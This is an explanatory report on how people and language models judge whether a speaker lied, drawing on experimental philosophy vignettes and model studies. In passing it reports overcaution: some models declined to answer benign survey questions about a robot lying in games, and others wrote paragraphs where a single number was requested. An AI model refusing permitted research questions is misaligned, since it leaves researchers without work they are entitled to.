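# Language models as informants on how words such as "lie" and "honest" are used

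## How researchers find out what people call a lie

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text that a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers have begun to give these programs survey questions written for people. Some of the questions contain a short story in which a character says something, and the respondent judges whether she lied. In such a study the model stands in for an informant, linguists' term for a speaker whose judgments researchers treat as evidence of how people use a language.

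To judge whether a model is a good informant about honesty words, such as "lie", "deceive", "mislead", "honest" and "dishonest", a researcher needs to compare its answers with the answers people give. People's answers come mostly from experimental philosophy, which studies philosophical concepts through surveys and experiments, usually with people who are not philosophers. Their answers about "lie" are surprisingly messy for such a common word.

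### Why a definition might have to fit usage

Descriptive usage is how speakers actually apply a word, as opposed to how they should apply it or what purpose the word serves. Most philosophers who write about lying want a definition that fits descriptive usage, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition is universally accepted. The dictionary definition requires a false statement and an intention to deceive. Under the definition most widely accepted among philosophers, even a true statement can be a lie if the speaker does not believe it and intends someone else to believe it.

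Several philosophers have argued that ordinary usage matters to what counts as a lie. Thomas Carson argued in 2006 that lying is an everyday concept which raises moral questions in everyday life, so anyone who wants to revise it bears the burden of proof. Viebahn quotes this argument in *What does it take to tell a lie?* and reports little dissent since. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, Arico and Fallis add that when a philosopher asks whether lying is always wrong without defining it, readers have to assume the question is about lying as people normally understand it. They grant that polling the public would be a hopeless way to learn about aluminium, but they think lying is different because it is a feature of the social world.

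For a long time, philosophers relied on their own intuitions about how people use the word "lie". But they disagree about the cases that would decide between their definitions, and Arico and Fallis worry that theoretical commitments have corrupted philosophers' intuitions, so researchers now survey ordinary speakers. Meibauer (2023) even argues, in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, that a realistic definition should cover certain indirect deceptions because average speakers count them as lies.

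A different view is that a definition should be judged by how well it serves its purpose. Arico and Fallis concede that philosophers ultimately want a definition that is useful in ethics and in the theory of knowledge, and that the best one for those purposes might not match usage, which might not even be consistent. Each of the definitions they compare also picks out something that can be wrong with a statement. One centres on the attempt to deceive, another on a guarantee of truth that the speaker gives in bad faith, much like a promise she does not intend to keep, and a third on breaking the conversational rule against saying what you believe to be false. A moral philosopher could have good reason to distinguish any of these from the others, whatever the public calls them. Psychologists who study lie detection could also have good reason to choose a definition that suits their work. Turri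 and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, quote a textbook that defines lying "solely from the perspective of the deceiver", which makes sense if you are trying to detect the deceiver's state of mind.

Surveys are still useful to someone who holds the tool view, because they can show how far a proposed definition departs from what listeners will take the word to mean. But the majority's answer would not settle the definition.

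### One story, worked through

Researchers usually use vignettes, short stories followed by a question such as "Did she lie?". In one vignette from *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022), Robert detests Ben, who won the job of mayor that Robert had wanted. People in their town already gossip about Ben's marriage. On a business trip to Paris, Robert runs into Ben and his wife Pia in a hotel bar and sees them kiss. Back home, he tells his friends at the tennis club that he saw Ben "kissing a woman".

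Every word of this is true. The friends will conclude that the woman was not Pia, which is what Robert wants. Philosophers of language use the term implicature for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. A deceptive implicature is a statement, often literally true, that suggests something the speaker believes to be false.

The story has to specify what happened in the bar, what Robert believes about it, and what he wants his friends to think. If the writer leaves one of these open, readers will fill the gap differently, and the experimenter won't know what they were judging.

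Wiegmann and colleagues wrote two other endings. In one, Robert adds that the woman was not Ben's wife, which makes the remark an outright lie. In the other, he adds that it was Pia, which makes it plainly true. Each participant saw only one kind of ending, across fourteen stories, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a sentence of the form "Robert lied to his friend". The outright lies scored close to 7 and the plain truths close to 1. Robert's true but deceptive remark averaged 5.05, above the midpoint of 4 but well below the outright lies. The grudge, the gossip and the bar are the same in all three versions, so the ending is the obvious explanation for the gap. The experimenters also included a check story about an honest mistake and excluded the data of anyone who called the mistake a lie.

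### Falsity, belief and intent

The use of this method for the English verb "lie" goes back to a 1981 study by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. They proposed that in a textbook lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They then wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these three features being present or absent. Respondents said whether the character had lied, or that they could not tell, and how sure they were that other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is).

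A story in which the statement was false, the speaker believed it was false and the speaker meant to deceive scored 6.96. In another, a girl named Katerina tells her mother she is sick to avoid an arithmetic test and, to her surprise, really is sick. Her statement is true, though she believed it was false and meant to deceive. It scored 5.16, with 50 of 68 respondents on the "lie" side, 14 on the other and 4 unable to say. A dinner guest who praises a dreadful party out of politeness, without expecting the hostess to believe him, says something false that he does not believe, but he does not intend to deceive. Arico and Fallis report scores of 4.70 for statements made without intent to deceive and 3.48 for statements the speaker did not believe to be false.

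According to a passage quoted on hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, Coleman and Kay ranked the features by comparing pairs of stories that differed in exactly two of them. Suppose one story has a false statement that the speaker believes, the other has a true statement that the speaker disbelieves, and the intent is the same in both. Whichever story scores higher shows which feature carries more weight. Belief consistently mattered most, followed by intent and then actual falsity.

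They concluded that "lie" is a prototype concept, which means that it has a central example and other cases belong to it more or less, depending on how closely they resemble that example. Lies need not all meet a single set of criteria. If they are right, "Did she lie?" will sometimes have no yes-or-no answer that all competent speakers share.

Turri and Turri point out several weaknesses in the study: the stories differed in more than the features under test, participants knew the study's purpose, and nothing guarded against a general tendency to agree or against effects of question order. The results may also depend on language. Researchers who repeated the study with speakers of Arabic and Spanish again found that the speaker's belief mattered most. But Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, translated the eight stories into Indonesian, analysed 102 responses, and found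 that for the word *bohong*, whether the statement was true mattered more than whether the speaker believed it. In a later dissertation, Adha reports the same result for Chinese speakers, while Hungarians and Russians put belief first. Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, had traced the meaning of the English word to cultural models of how people exchange information, and on that account we should expect some variation between cultures. The findings below are therefore about the English word "lie", not about lying in general.

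### Lies that fool nobody

A bald-faced lie is a lie that both speaker and listener know to be one. In Carson's example, a student has cheated and knows that the dean has proof. He also knows that the dean, who fears lawsuits, punishes only students who confess, so he says he did not cheat. If lying requires an intention to deceive, he has apparently not lied, since he can hardly hope to fool the dean.

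Arico and Fallis gave stories of this kind to 216 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. They wrote six storylines, each in four versions: a truth, a straightforward lie, a bald-faced lie, and a falsehood with a disclaimer (along the lines of "but I am really bad with dates"). Bald-faced lies had an average rating of 6.88 out of 7, and straightforward lies 6.89. Nearly 94% of participants gave the bald-faced lie the maximum rating. Falsehoods with a disclaimer still averaged 6.34.

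This result is surprising given the 4.70 in the older study. Neither the polite guest nor the cheating student is described as intending to deceive, yet people are nearly unanimous about one and lukewarm about the other. A plausible explanation is that "no intent to deceive" is too coarse a description, and that respondents also react to the difference between being courteous and avoiding punishment.

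It is also unclear whether respondents think bald-faced liars lack an intent to deceive. Arico and Fallis did not ask. Later experimenters did, and Viebahn reports that their participants called bald-faced lies lies but also said the speakers meant to deceive, which makes the original finding much weaker evidence. In *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow*, Krstić and Wiegmann tried a clearer case. Pinocchio, with a murderer hiding in his house and listening, tells the police that the man is not there. He knows the police will see his nose grow and realize that the man is inside. Viebahn reports that clear majorities said that Pinocchio lied and that he did not intend to deceive the police. This is better evidence, although the example is rather unusual.

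A second experiment by Arico and Fallis shows that something in a story other than the features being tested can affect people's answers. The story described a senator who says something false about an opponent. The experiment varied whether he was on a comedy show or the evening news, and which of the two he believed he was on. His belief affected the ratings much more than which show he was really on. But even when he was on the comedy show and knew it, the average rating was 4.50, on the "lied" side of the scale, which none of the definitions being tested predicted. Perhaps people assume that politicians lie, or perhaps the joke was not funny enough for anyone to recognise it as one.

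### True statements meant to deceive

Katerina's case has led to the longest dispute in the field, much of it about the wording of questions. In 2015 Turri and Turri tested a similar story. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. When asked a plain yes-or-no question, 78% of participants judged that Jacob lied or did not tell the truth.

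Turri and Turri suspected that the format produced this answer. Participants might be describing how things look to Jacob, who thinks he is lying, or calling his statement a lie because they had no other way to blame him. When the researchers offered answers that separated trying to lie from succeeding, far fewer participants counted the statement as a lie. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

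Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied in 2016. According to Viebahn, they suspected that the new wording had led participants to think the task was about whether Jacob's statement was false. They therefore stated in each answer option that what Jacob said turned out to be true, so participants didn't need to convey this through their choice. With this change, most participants again said that Jacob had lied.

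| Answers offered about Jacob | Share counting his true statement as a lie |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78% |
| Four options, including "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie" | 5% |
| "Actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied" | 10% |
| The same pair, each noting that what he said turned out to be true | 81% |

In a control story, a man makes a promise and then fails to keep it. Most participants chose "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise" over the option that he succeeded in making one, even though he clearly did make one. They seem to have used "failed" to report how the story ended.

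Turri and Turri returned to the question in 2021 with different measures in *Lying, Fast and Slow*. In one experiment, 125 people read about a speaker who says something she believes to be false. In one story, Karen tells a neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool, although she thinks they did. Participants had to reflect for at least thirty seconds and knew they might have to justify their answer. The statement was called a lie by 94% of participants when it was false and by 58% when it happened to be true. In a speeded task the figures were 90% and 59%, and people took about a fifth of a second longer to judge the true statements. When participants could choose between "thinks she lied and did actually lie" and "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", most again chose the second.

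Later tests cast doubt on the last of these results. In one, experimenters gave people the Karen story with the same two options, then asked them to classify the answer they had just given. Of the 266 who had picked "did not actually lie", 154 classified that answer as "Karen did lie". In another group, 123 of 150 people chose "lied although what she said was factually true" over "did not lie because what she said was factually true".

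On balance the evidence favours the view that, for most English speakers, a dishonest statement is still a lie if it happens to be true. But the 2021 figures for plain questions, in which truth lowers the share who say "lie" by around a third, are hard to explain away. Across these studies, between a fifth and two fifths of people decline to call the true statement a lie when asked directly. Turri and Turri moved from holding that falsity is required to favouring a prototype reading, on which falsity is central to the concept of lying but not required, just as flight is central to our idea of a bird even though penguins are birds. They also leave open that people have several concepts of lying. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with a survey that records only the majority answer.

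### Deceiving by implicature

Many philosophers hold that a deceptive implicature misleads but is not a lie. The usual example is a doctor whose dying patient asks how her son is. The doctor knows that the son has just died and says, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." Viebahn expects most ordinary speakers to agree that this is not a lie.

Wiegmann and colleagues used fourteen stories to test how far this generalises. About 400 people took part, and the analysis covers 371 of them, of whom 185 rated the deceptive implicatures. The implicatures scored above the midpoint in ten stories, were statistically indistinguishable from it in three, and fell below it in one. In one story, a hotel manager who owns four cars refuses to lend his car to a man with a sick wife, saying "I own one car". This scored 6.51, close to an outright lie. In another, a man says "I believe that he has a girlfriend"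 when he knows it for certain, which scored 3.14. In every story, the implicature scored lower than the outright lie built from the same material.

To find out what separates the manager from the man who says "I believe", the experimenters asked a separate group how far each speaker had committed himself to the false suggestion. A speaker was committed, roughly, if he could not plausibly deny having communicated it. Across the fourteen stories, average commitment ratings correlated closely with average lie ratings, at 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Ratings of whether the statement was factually false had a much weaker correlation, at 0.46. This is suggestive, but most people don't use the phrase "committed himself to the claim", and some participants may have taken it to mean "claimed".

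Each of the 185 participants varied their ratings across the fourteen stories, so none was simply strict or lenient. Of these participants, 78 used both ends of the scale, giving at least one story a 1 and another a 7. An informant, human or otherwise, that applied a single rule to every deceptive implicature would not resemble anyone in the sample.

Earlier results had suggested the opposite. Weissman and Terkourafi found that most of their fifteen implicatures scored below the midpoint. Wiegmann later repeated their study, got the same result, and then ran it again with the speaker's intention to deceive stated explicitly. According to Viebahn, ratings rose for all fifteen stories, and nine were clearly above the midpoint. So a good part of the disagreement arose because the original stories hadn't made the speaker's intention to deceive explicit.

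Participants may also say "lied" because the survey offers no better word. Wiegmann and colleagues did not include "misled" as an option and acknowledge that including it might have lowered their ratings. Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, did include it when they studied a different kind of indirect deception, using questions such as "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", asked by a speaker who knows that John does not. Participants still called such questions lies when they could have answered that the speaker misled or deceived, and they distinguished them from clear cases of misleading. Reins and Wiegmann, in *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?*, also found, with 300 participants, that people think it possible to lie by indirect means. The folk concept seems broader than most philosophers' definitions, though it does not cover every deception.

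### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, they train a network of adjustable numbers on an enormous quantity of text. The network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next one more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given Robert's story and the question "Did he lie?", it might produce an answer or a second question, as though the text were a worksheet. In the second stage, called tuning, developers train the base model to follow instructions and give answers that raters or written standards favour. They typically use sample answers written by people and judgments about which of two answers is better. The chatbots that most people know are tuned models. The text used in the first stage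 contains countless ordinary uses of "lie" and much writing about what lying is, while the raters' judgments and written standards used in the second often reflect particular views about honesty. When a tuned model answers that Robert lied, either stage could have influenced the answer.

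## What models say about stories of lying and deception

Researchers have asked models four kinds of questions about stories like the following, usually under the general heading of deception. Robert truthfully tells his friends that he saw Ben "kissing a woman" so that they will suspect an affair. A researcher could ask the model whether Robert lied, why he chose those words, or whether it was morally permissible for him to deceive his friends. She could also leave out the rest of the story, including the hotel bar and the grudge, show the model only Robert's remark, and ask whether the speaker is being deceptive.

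Only the question of whether Robert lied makes the model do an informant's job, which is to apply an honesty word to a case whose facts the story has already settled. A model could do well on the other three and still use "lie" in a way that no English speaker would. It could also use the word exactly as people do and still do badly on them, perhaps because its moral verdicts are stricter than most people's, or because a remark on its own gives no clue to what the speaker believed. (Some studies test whether a model can itself plant a false belief in someone, as Hagendorff (2023) did with GPT-4 and earlier models. That is an ability, and it has little to do with how a model uses words.)

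### Did the speaker lie?

Very few researchers have directly asked a model whether someone in a story lied. In his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Contribution to Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy*, Shurakov (2025) summarises an experiment that he and three colleagues ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This seems to be the only experiment so far that compares a model's answers to "Did x lie?" with people's answers about the same stories.

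The stories came from a cross-cultural survey that Wiegmann and others published in 2024. Its participants lived in ten countries and answered in English, German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Hebrew. They read ten stories in which a character deceives someone by implicature, and then a control story. After rating how bad the character's action was, they answered "Did x lie?" with yes or no in one condition, and judged whether what x said was true or false in the other. They then said how confident they were.

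Shurakov and his coauthors wrote a script that asked GPT-4 the same questions and collected 30 responses for each story in the six languages. Human participants remember earlier stories, so the script also sent GPT-4 its previous answers. It included answers for at most three stories at a time because longer histories exceeded the model's limit.

GPT-4's verdicts correlated strongly with people's, which means that it leaned towards "lie" in roughly the same stories as they did. But it attributed lies more often than people did (71% against 57%) and falsity less often (42% against 49%). Both differences were statistically significant.

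These figures suggest that GPT-4 separates lying from saying something false more sharply than people do. The gap between the two percentages is 29 points for GPT-4 and 8 for people. Someone who feels deceived by a true remark may be inclined to call it both a lie and false because he doesn't separate what the speaker stated from what the speaker suggested. GPT-4 seems readier to call the remark a lie while granting that it was true. This is a guess, since we can't tell from averages which answers went together. Still, GPT-4 is unlikely to be merely repeating the view of most philosophers, who hold that a misleading truth is not a lie. If it were, it would have called these remarks lies less often than people did.

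One reason to be careful with the 14-point difference is the answer scale. The script instructed GPT-4 to treat the answer options as the two ends of a scale and respond with a number, "considering the middle ground as well", whereas people had to choose yes or no. If that instruction covered the lie question, then 71% is GPT-4's average position on the scale, while 57% is the share of people who chose yes. A model that answered 5 out of 7 on every run would score about 67% without ever giving a clear yes.

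The other possible explanation is the order of the questions. GPT-4 gave its moral ratings first, and it judged the characters' actions more harshly than people did. Having a harsh rating already in the conversation may have made it more likely to answer "lie". An experimenter could check this by asking the lie question alone.

GPT-4 is also several generations old. Shurakov calls for tests of newer systems and names GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, most of which are now old too. No comparable study of a 2026 model seems to have appeared, so the direct evidence on how models apply the word "lie" to deception stories comes from one model, eleven stories and one type of deception.

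### Was it permissible to deceive?

In a better documented experiment, models answered a moral question about deception stories. It was one of eight psychology experiments that Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated on four tuned models in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. Neele Engelmann, a coauthor, had already run the deception experiment with people.

Engelmann wrote three stories, each in three versions, so that deceiving would seem forbidden in one version, permissible in another and obligatory in the third. One story resembles the philosophers' example about the dying patient and her son. In the "forbidden" version, the doctor knows that the patient would want the truth even if it hurts, but he is busy and doesn't feel like comforting anyone. In the "permissible" version, she has less than an hour to live and he wants her to go peacefully. In the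 "obligatory" version, the patient has survived a heart attack and will recover fully if she rests, but the slightest agitation would kill her. Her visiting sister knows that the patient's son has broken his leg. Each version ends with the doctor or the sister wanting the patient to believe that her son is fine.

The respondent then completes the sentence "Doing that would be…" with "forbidden", "permissible" or "obligatory". Each option has a short gloss, such as "it is morally wrong to deceive in this situation" for "forbidden". Most of Engelmann's human participants chose the answer she had expected in every version.

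Almeida and colleagues ran each model 100 times. In every run the model received all three stories, each in one of three versions picked at random, so each of the nine texts got about 33 answers per model. The script kept the earlier stories and answers in the conversation, as in Shurakov's experiment, and cleared them before the next run. The researchers also raised the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, because earlier work had found that models gave almost the same answer every time at the default setting.

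Before the stories, the model was given a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Its wording varied with the type of question. Typically, the model was told that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales, and that it must return only a number and not explain its reasoning. This is an odd way to brief an informant, because the model was not asked for the answer an ordinary speaker would give, and reminding it that it is an AI could well favour whatever its developers trained it to say in that role.

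The prompt also didn't always produce a usable answer. Llama 2 always wrote paragraphs instead of picking an option, and Claude 2.1 did so in 73% of its answers, so the researchers dropped both models from the comparison. A third of Gemini Pro's answers were unusable too. These losses might matter, because if a model tends to write a paragraph when a case is delicate, the usable answers come disproportionately from the easy cases.

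| Respondent | Release date | Usable answers | Correlation with people | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | December 2023 | 67% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 27% | dropped | dropped |
| Llama 2 Chat 70b | July 2023 | 0% | dropped | dropped |

Almeida and colleagues scored "forbidden" as 0, "permissible" as 1 and "obligatory" as 2, and averaged the scores for each of the nine texts. They then correlated the nine human averages with the nine from each model. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few points, especially for Gemini Pro, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.96.

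The design makes a high correlation, such as the 0.96 here, easy to reach because Engelmann wrote the versions to differ widely. A respondent that noticed the obvious cues (the busy doctor, the last hour of life, the fatal agitation) and gave the expected answer every time would correlate very highly with the human averages without resembling any human sample. GPT-4 came close to doing this. It gave the expected answer on every run for all six "forbidden" and "permissible" texts, whereas between 10% and 40% of people, depending on the text, gave a different answer.

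The standard deviations measure this spread. The figure is 0 if everyone gives the same answer to a text, 0.30 if 90% say "permissible" and 10% say "forbidden", and 0.49 if the split is 60–40. People averaged 0.53. GPT-4 averaged 0.16, but its spread was uneven. Six of its nine figures were exactly zero, so the other three must have averaged about 0.48. GPT-4 therefore gave the same answer every time on most of the texts, but its answers varied nearly as much as people's usually do on the ones where deceiving was supposed to be a duty. Almeida and colleagues describe the fixed answers as a case of the correct-answer effect, a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer on every run to questions that people disagree about.

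GPT-4 also chose "obligatory" less often than people did on the "obligatory" texts. Almeida and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have steered it away from endorsing deception, but they have no data on this. Gemini Pro was similarly unlikely to call deception obligatory, but it sometimes rated deception as permissible where people clearly thought it was forbidden.

We learn little from this about what either model counts as deception. The story about the son stops before anyone has said anything to the patient, and the answer options already describe what comes next as deceiving. A respondent never has to decide whether "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be a lie, which is the question on which philosophers and much of the public disagree. Two respondents could both answer "permissible" even if one thinks the doctor would be lying and the other thinks he would only be misleading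 her, and two who agree about the word could still disagree about whether a dying woman is owed the truth.

There is also direct evidence that people's judgments about whether someone lied can differ from their judgments about whether he acted wrongly. In a study by Shurakov and Wiegmann, George has his flatmate sneak peanuts into Frida's dinner and then tells her, truthfully, that he didn't put any in. Frida merely dislikes peanuts in one version and has a deadly allergy to them in the other, but this made no significant difference to whether people said George had lied. Their moral ratings hardly differed either, so the researchers tried a stronger contrast, between stories in which lying was forbidden and stories in which it was obligatory. A first experiment found an effect on the lie judgments, but a better controlled one found no significant effect. If people's use of "lie" depends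 little on whether the speaker was right to say what he said, a model could match their moral verdicts perfectly without matching their use of the word.

A smaller study shows how a researcher's definition can hide a question about usage. For *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people and six models whether a robot should lie in four situations. In the two risky situations, the robot was helping an older adult sort pills or teaching a child to swim. In the other two, it was playing a game with an older adult or a child. In October 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude, Llama 2 and Coral about each situation once.

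People and models nearly all agreed that the robot should not give false information about pills or swimming, but they disagreed about the games. People were more willing to let the robot lose on purpose, especially to a frustrated opponent, while most of the models answered that it should play fairly. GPT-4 was the exception. It differed from the human majority only by recommending that the robot lose on purpose after a child's poor move, which 54% of people opposed when the child was calm and 52% when the child was frustrated. Claude declined to answer the question about the swimming child, and Coral declined to answer any of the questions.

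This study used a single run per situation, so it can't show how firm any model's answer was. It is also unclear whether the disagreement is about lying. Rogers and colleagues defined deception as choosing actions to manipulate beliefs, and used "lying" as a synonym. By that definition, losing a board game on purpose is a lie. Many English speakers would probably say it isn't, but neither they nor the models were asked.

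### Why did the speaker say it?

Questions about motive matter because an informant's verdict on a story is useful only if the informant has understood it. A model that misreads the speaker's purpose is judging a different case from the one people judged.

In an early test, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) gave models multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of indirect or playful language. One set, "Deceits", concerns white lies. In a sample item, Henry reluctantly switches off the TV he has been watching and picks up a textbook. Shortly afterwards his mother comes in and asks what he has been doing, and he says, "Reading." The question is why he said this. The correct answer is that he doesn't want to get into trouble for not studying. Another option, based on a literal reading of his reply,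 is that he has been reading for some time, and the remaining two are simply wrong.

The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (2022) and were compared with 374 people. The smallest models did no better than chance. The largest beat chance on the deceits, and when they were wrong they mostly picked the literal option, as people did. When the experimenters removed the story, leaving only the remark and the question, accuracy on the deceits fell for both models and people, so the models were using the context. But the models still did reasonably well on most tasks when the words of the story were shuffled, which suggests they relied more on telltale words than on following what Henry was trying to do. Hu and colleagues found the closest item-by-item match between models and people in other tasks, such as irony and metaphor.

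Henry would make a good test case for the word "lie". He had a book open when his mother came in, so "Reading" is arguably a half-truth, and people might disagree about whether he lied. The correct answer about his motive fits either view. Researchers still use these materials. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) includes 100 instances of the deceits questions, and the task is still to interpret the speaker.

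*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of white lies, with 100 conversations and about 6,700 questions. Each conversation involves a truth, a lie, and the real reason for the lie. For instance, someone who wants to turn down an invitation without hurting the host says that she has a reservation tonight. In the easiest version, another part of the conversation reveals that she has no reservation. In a harder one, it reveals only that she hasn't decided what to do tonight. In the hardest, it reveals her motive but not the truth. Some characters leave the room during the conversation, so different people know different things.

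Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o (August 2024), OpenAI's reasoning models o1 (December 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025), and DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models from September 2024 to March 2025. Two of their questions are relevant here, "Is the statement X told Y true?" and "Why did X say that to Y?" Every model got both questions right in fewer than half of the cases. Twelve people who answered a sample of the questions got more than 85% right on every task.

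Accuracy on the truth questions fell as the difficulty level rose. DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) answered 79% correctly when the conversation contained a plain contradiction, 52% when the evidence was only suggestive, and 35% when the model had to infer the falsehood from the motive. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 79% to 61%. Models did very well on conventional falsehoods, such as telling a child that Santa is real, which they could recognise without following the conversation.

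The answer format made an even bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but when it had to state the motive in its own words, it scored between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method. GPT-4o fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. Some of this drop may be due to the scoring, since one method only counted shared words. Even so, it is a reason for caution about multiple-choice surveys of models, because the options can supply an understanding of the story that the model wouldn't have reached without them. Answer options had also swayed people in the dispute over Jacob and the grocery store.

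Liu and colleagues treat "not true" as a sign that the model has recognised a lie. This is often harmless for white lies, but it assumes that a lie has to be false, which is disputed. They also did not ask the model whether the white lies were lies. Its answers on a hundred such cases would have been informative, because Coleman and Kay's respondents were lukewarm about saying that the polite dinner guest had lied.

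### Is this text deceptive?

Detecting lies is a very different task from judging whether a character in a story lied, although the answer in detection studies is also often "lying" or "not lying". In a vignette, the narrator reports what the speaker believes and the respondent only has to decide what to call the statement, whereas in a detection study the respondent sees the speaker's words and has to guess the belief.

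In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) separate belief from fact more carefully than the other studies do. They had people write short arguments for a given claim, in German or English, and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the claim was true. Someone who wrongly believes that camels store water in their humps is therefore honest when arguing for this, and deceptive when arguing, correctly, that the humps contain fat.

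The researchers then asked models whether the writer of each text was being deceptive. In the prompt, they defined deception, explained that a writer might hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy, and asked for a true-or-false answer in a field named "is_lying" and a reason. The first round used Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. In later rounds, they varied the prompt and added larger models, including GPT-4o (May 2024) and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024).

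The models did little better than guessing on these arguments. On a combined accuracy score where chance is about 0.50, the best results were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one 0.73 that came mostly from labelling everything deceptive. With a simple prompt, the models called most texts truthful. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step pushed them towards "deceptive" without making them much more accurate, while the larger models leaned towards "truthful" under every type of prompt.

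Velutharambath and colleagues grouped the reasons Mistral gave for its incorrect judgments. When it wrongly judged an honest text deceptive, the most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. When it failed to identify a deceptive text, it often cited factual accuracy, along with an honest tone or a coherent account. The researchers conclude that the model used factual correctness as a proxy for honesty, even though the prompt had warned against doing so.

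The camel texts complicate this conclusion a little. The researchers print four of them, two honest and two deceptive. In each pair, one text says the humps contain fat and the other says they store water. Mistral labelled all four truthful and praised every writer for accuracy. So its labels did not depend much on the facts either, and a confident, plausible tone seems to have been enough for a text to be labelled truthful.

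Models may rely on factual accuracy to identify lies when they have no information about what the speaker believes. Velutharambath and colleagues gave models only the text, and found no wording that reliably separated the deceptive arguments from the honest ones. When a story does state what the speaker believes, as in Shurakov's experiment, GPT-4 readily attributes lies to speakers whose statements are literally true. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that models use "lie" to mean "false statement". That usage would make them poor informants, since for English speakers the speaker's belief matters most.

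Other detection studies show that verdicts can vary widely with the set-up. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports nearly 1,000 judgments by people and models, including GPT-4. People judged 59% to 64% of messages truthful, while models judged 67% to 99% truthful, depending on the prompt. People's accuracy was close to chance, at 50% to 53%. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) notes that such a bias is fairly easy to measure in a model, but its source is much harder to find.

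A later set of 12 experiments, run by researchers at Michigan State University and the University of Oklahoma, pointed in the opposite direction. According to MSUToday (2025), more than 19,000 AI "participants", models playing assigned personas, judged whether people were lying. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* gives their accuracy as 85.8% for lies and 19.5% for truths. If each persona had to choose one verdict or the other, they called about 80% of the true statements lies, and they would have been right about 53% of the time on an equal mix of lies and truths. The difference between studies probably comes from how suspicious the prompt, the persona and the material make a model's answers, rather than from a change in the meaning it attaches to "lie". To study the word itself, a researcher has to remove that influence by stating in the story what the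 speaker believes.

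## What happens when models retake philosophy surveys

Only one experiment seems to have compared a model's use of "lie" with people's, but researchers have given models surveys about many other concepts. Philosophers have spent decades trying to define words like "intentionally", "cause" and "consent", just as they have with "lie", and surveys found that the public uses these words in ways that surprised many philosophers. A model that systematically mishandles such words might well mishandle words about honesty in the same way.

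### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a study in which some participants read a short story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the help.

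The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, so whether people call a side effect intentional seems to depend partly on whether it is good or bad. Philosophers still argue about whether this is a bias or part of what "intentional" means.

Almeida and colleagues, who also ran the deception study with the doctor and the dying patient, collected 100 responses to this story from each of the four models they tested. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional in every run and never called the help intentional. Llama 2 also called the harm intentional more often than the help, but the difference was smaller.

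All four models therefore reproduced a finding that had surprised philosophers. This counts in their favour, though the story is famous and their training text probably contained discussions of it. But three of them showed a gap of 100 percentage points, compared with 59 among people. Nearly one in five people think the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, and nearly one in four think he helped it intentionally. A linguist who relied on these three models would miss both minorities.

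The size of the effect also varies a great deal between models. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 similar stories to base models and to tuned versions of the same models. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The researchers measured the effect as the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

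| Model | Gap in base model | Gap in tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
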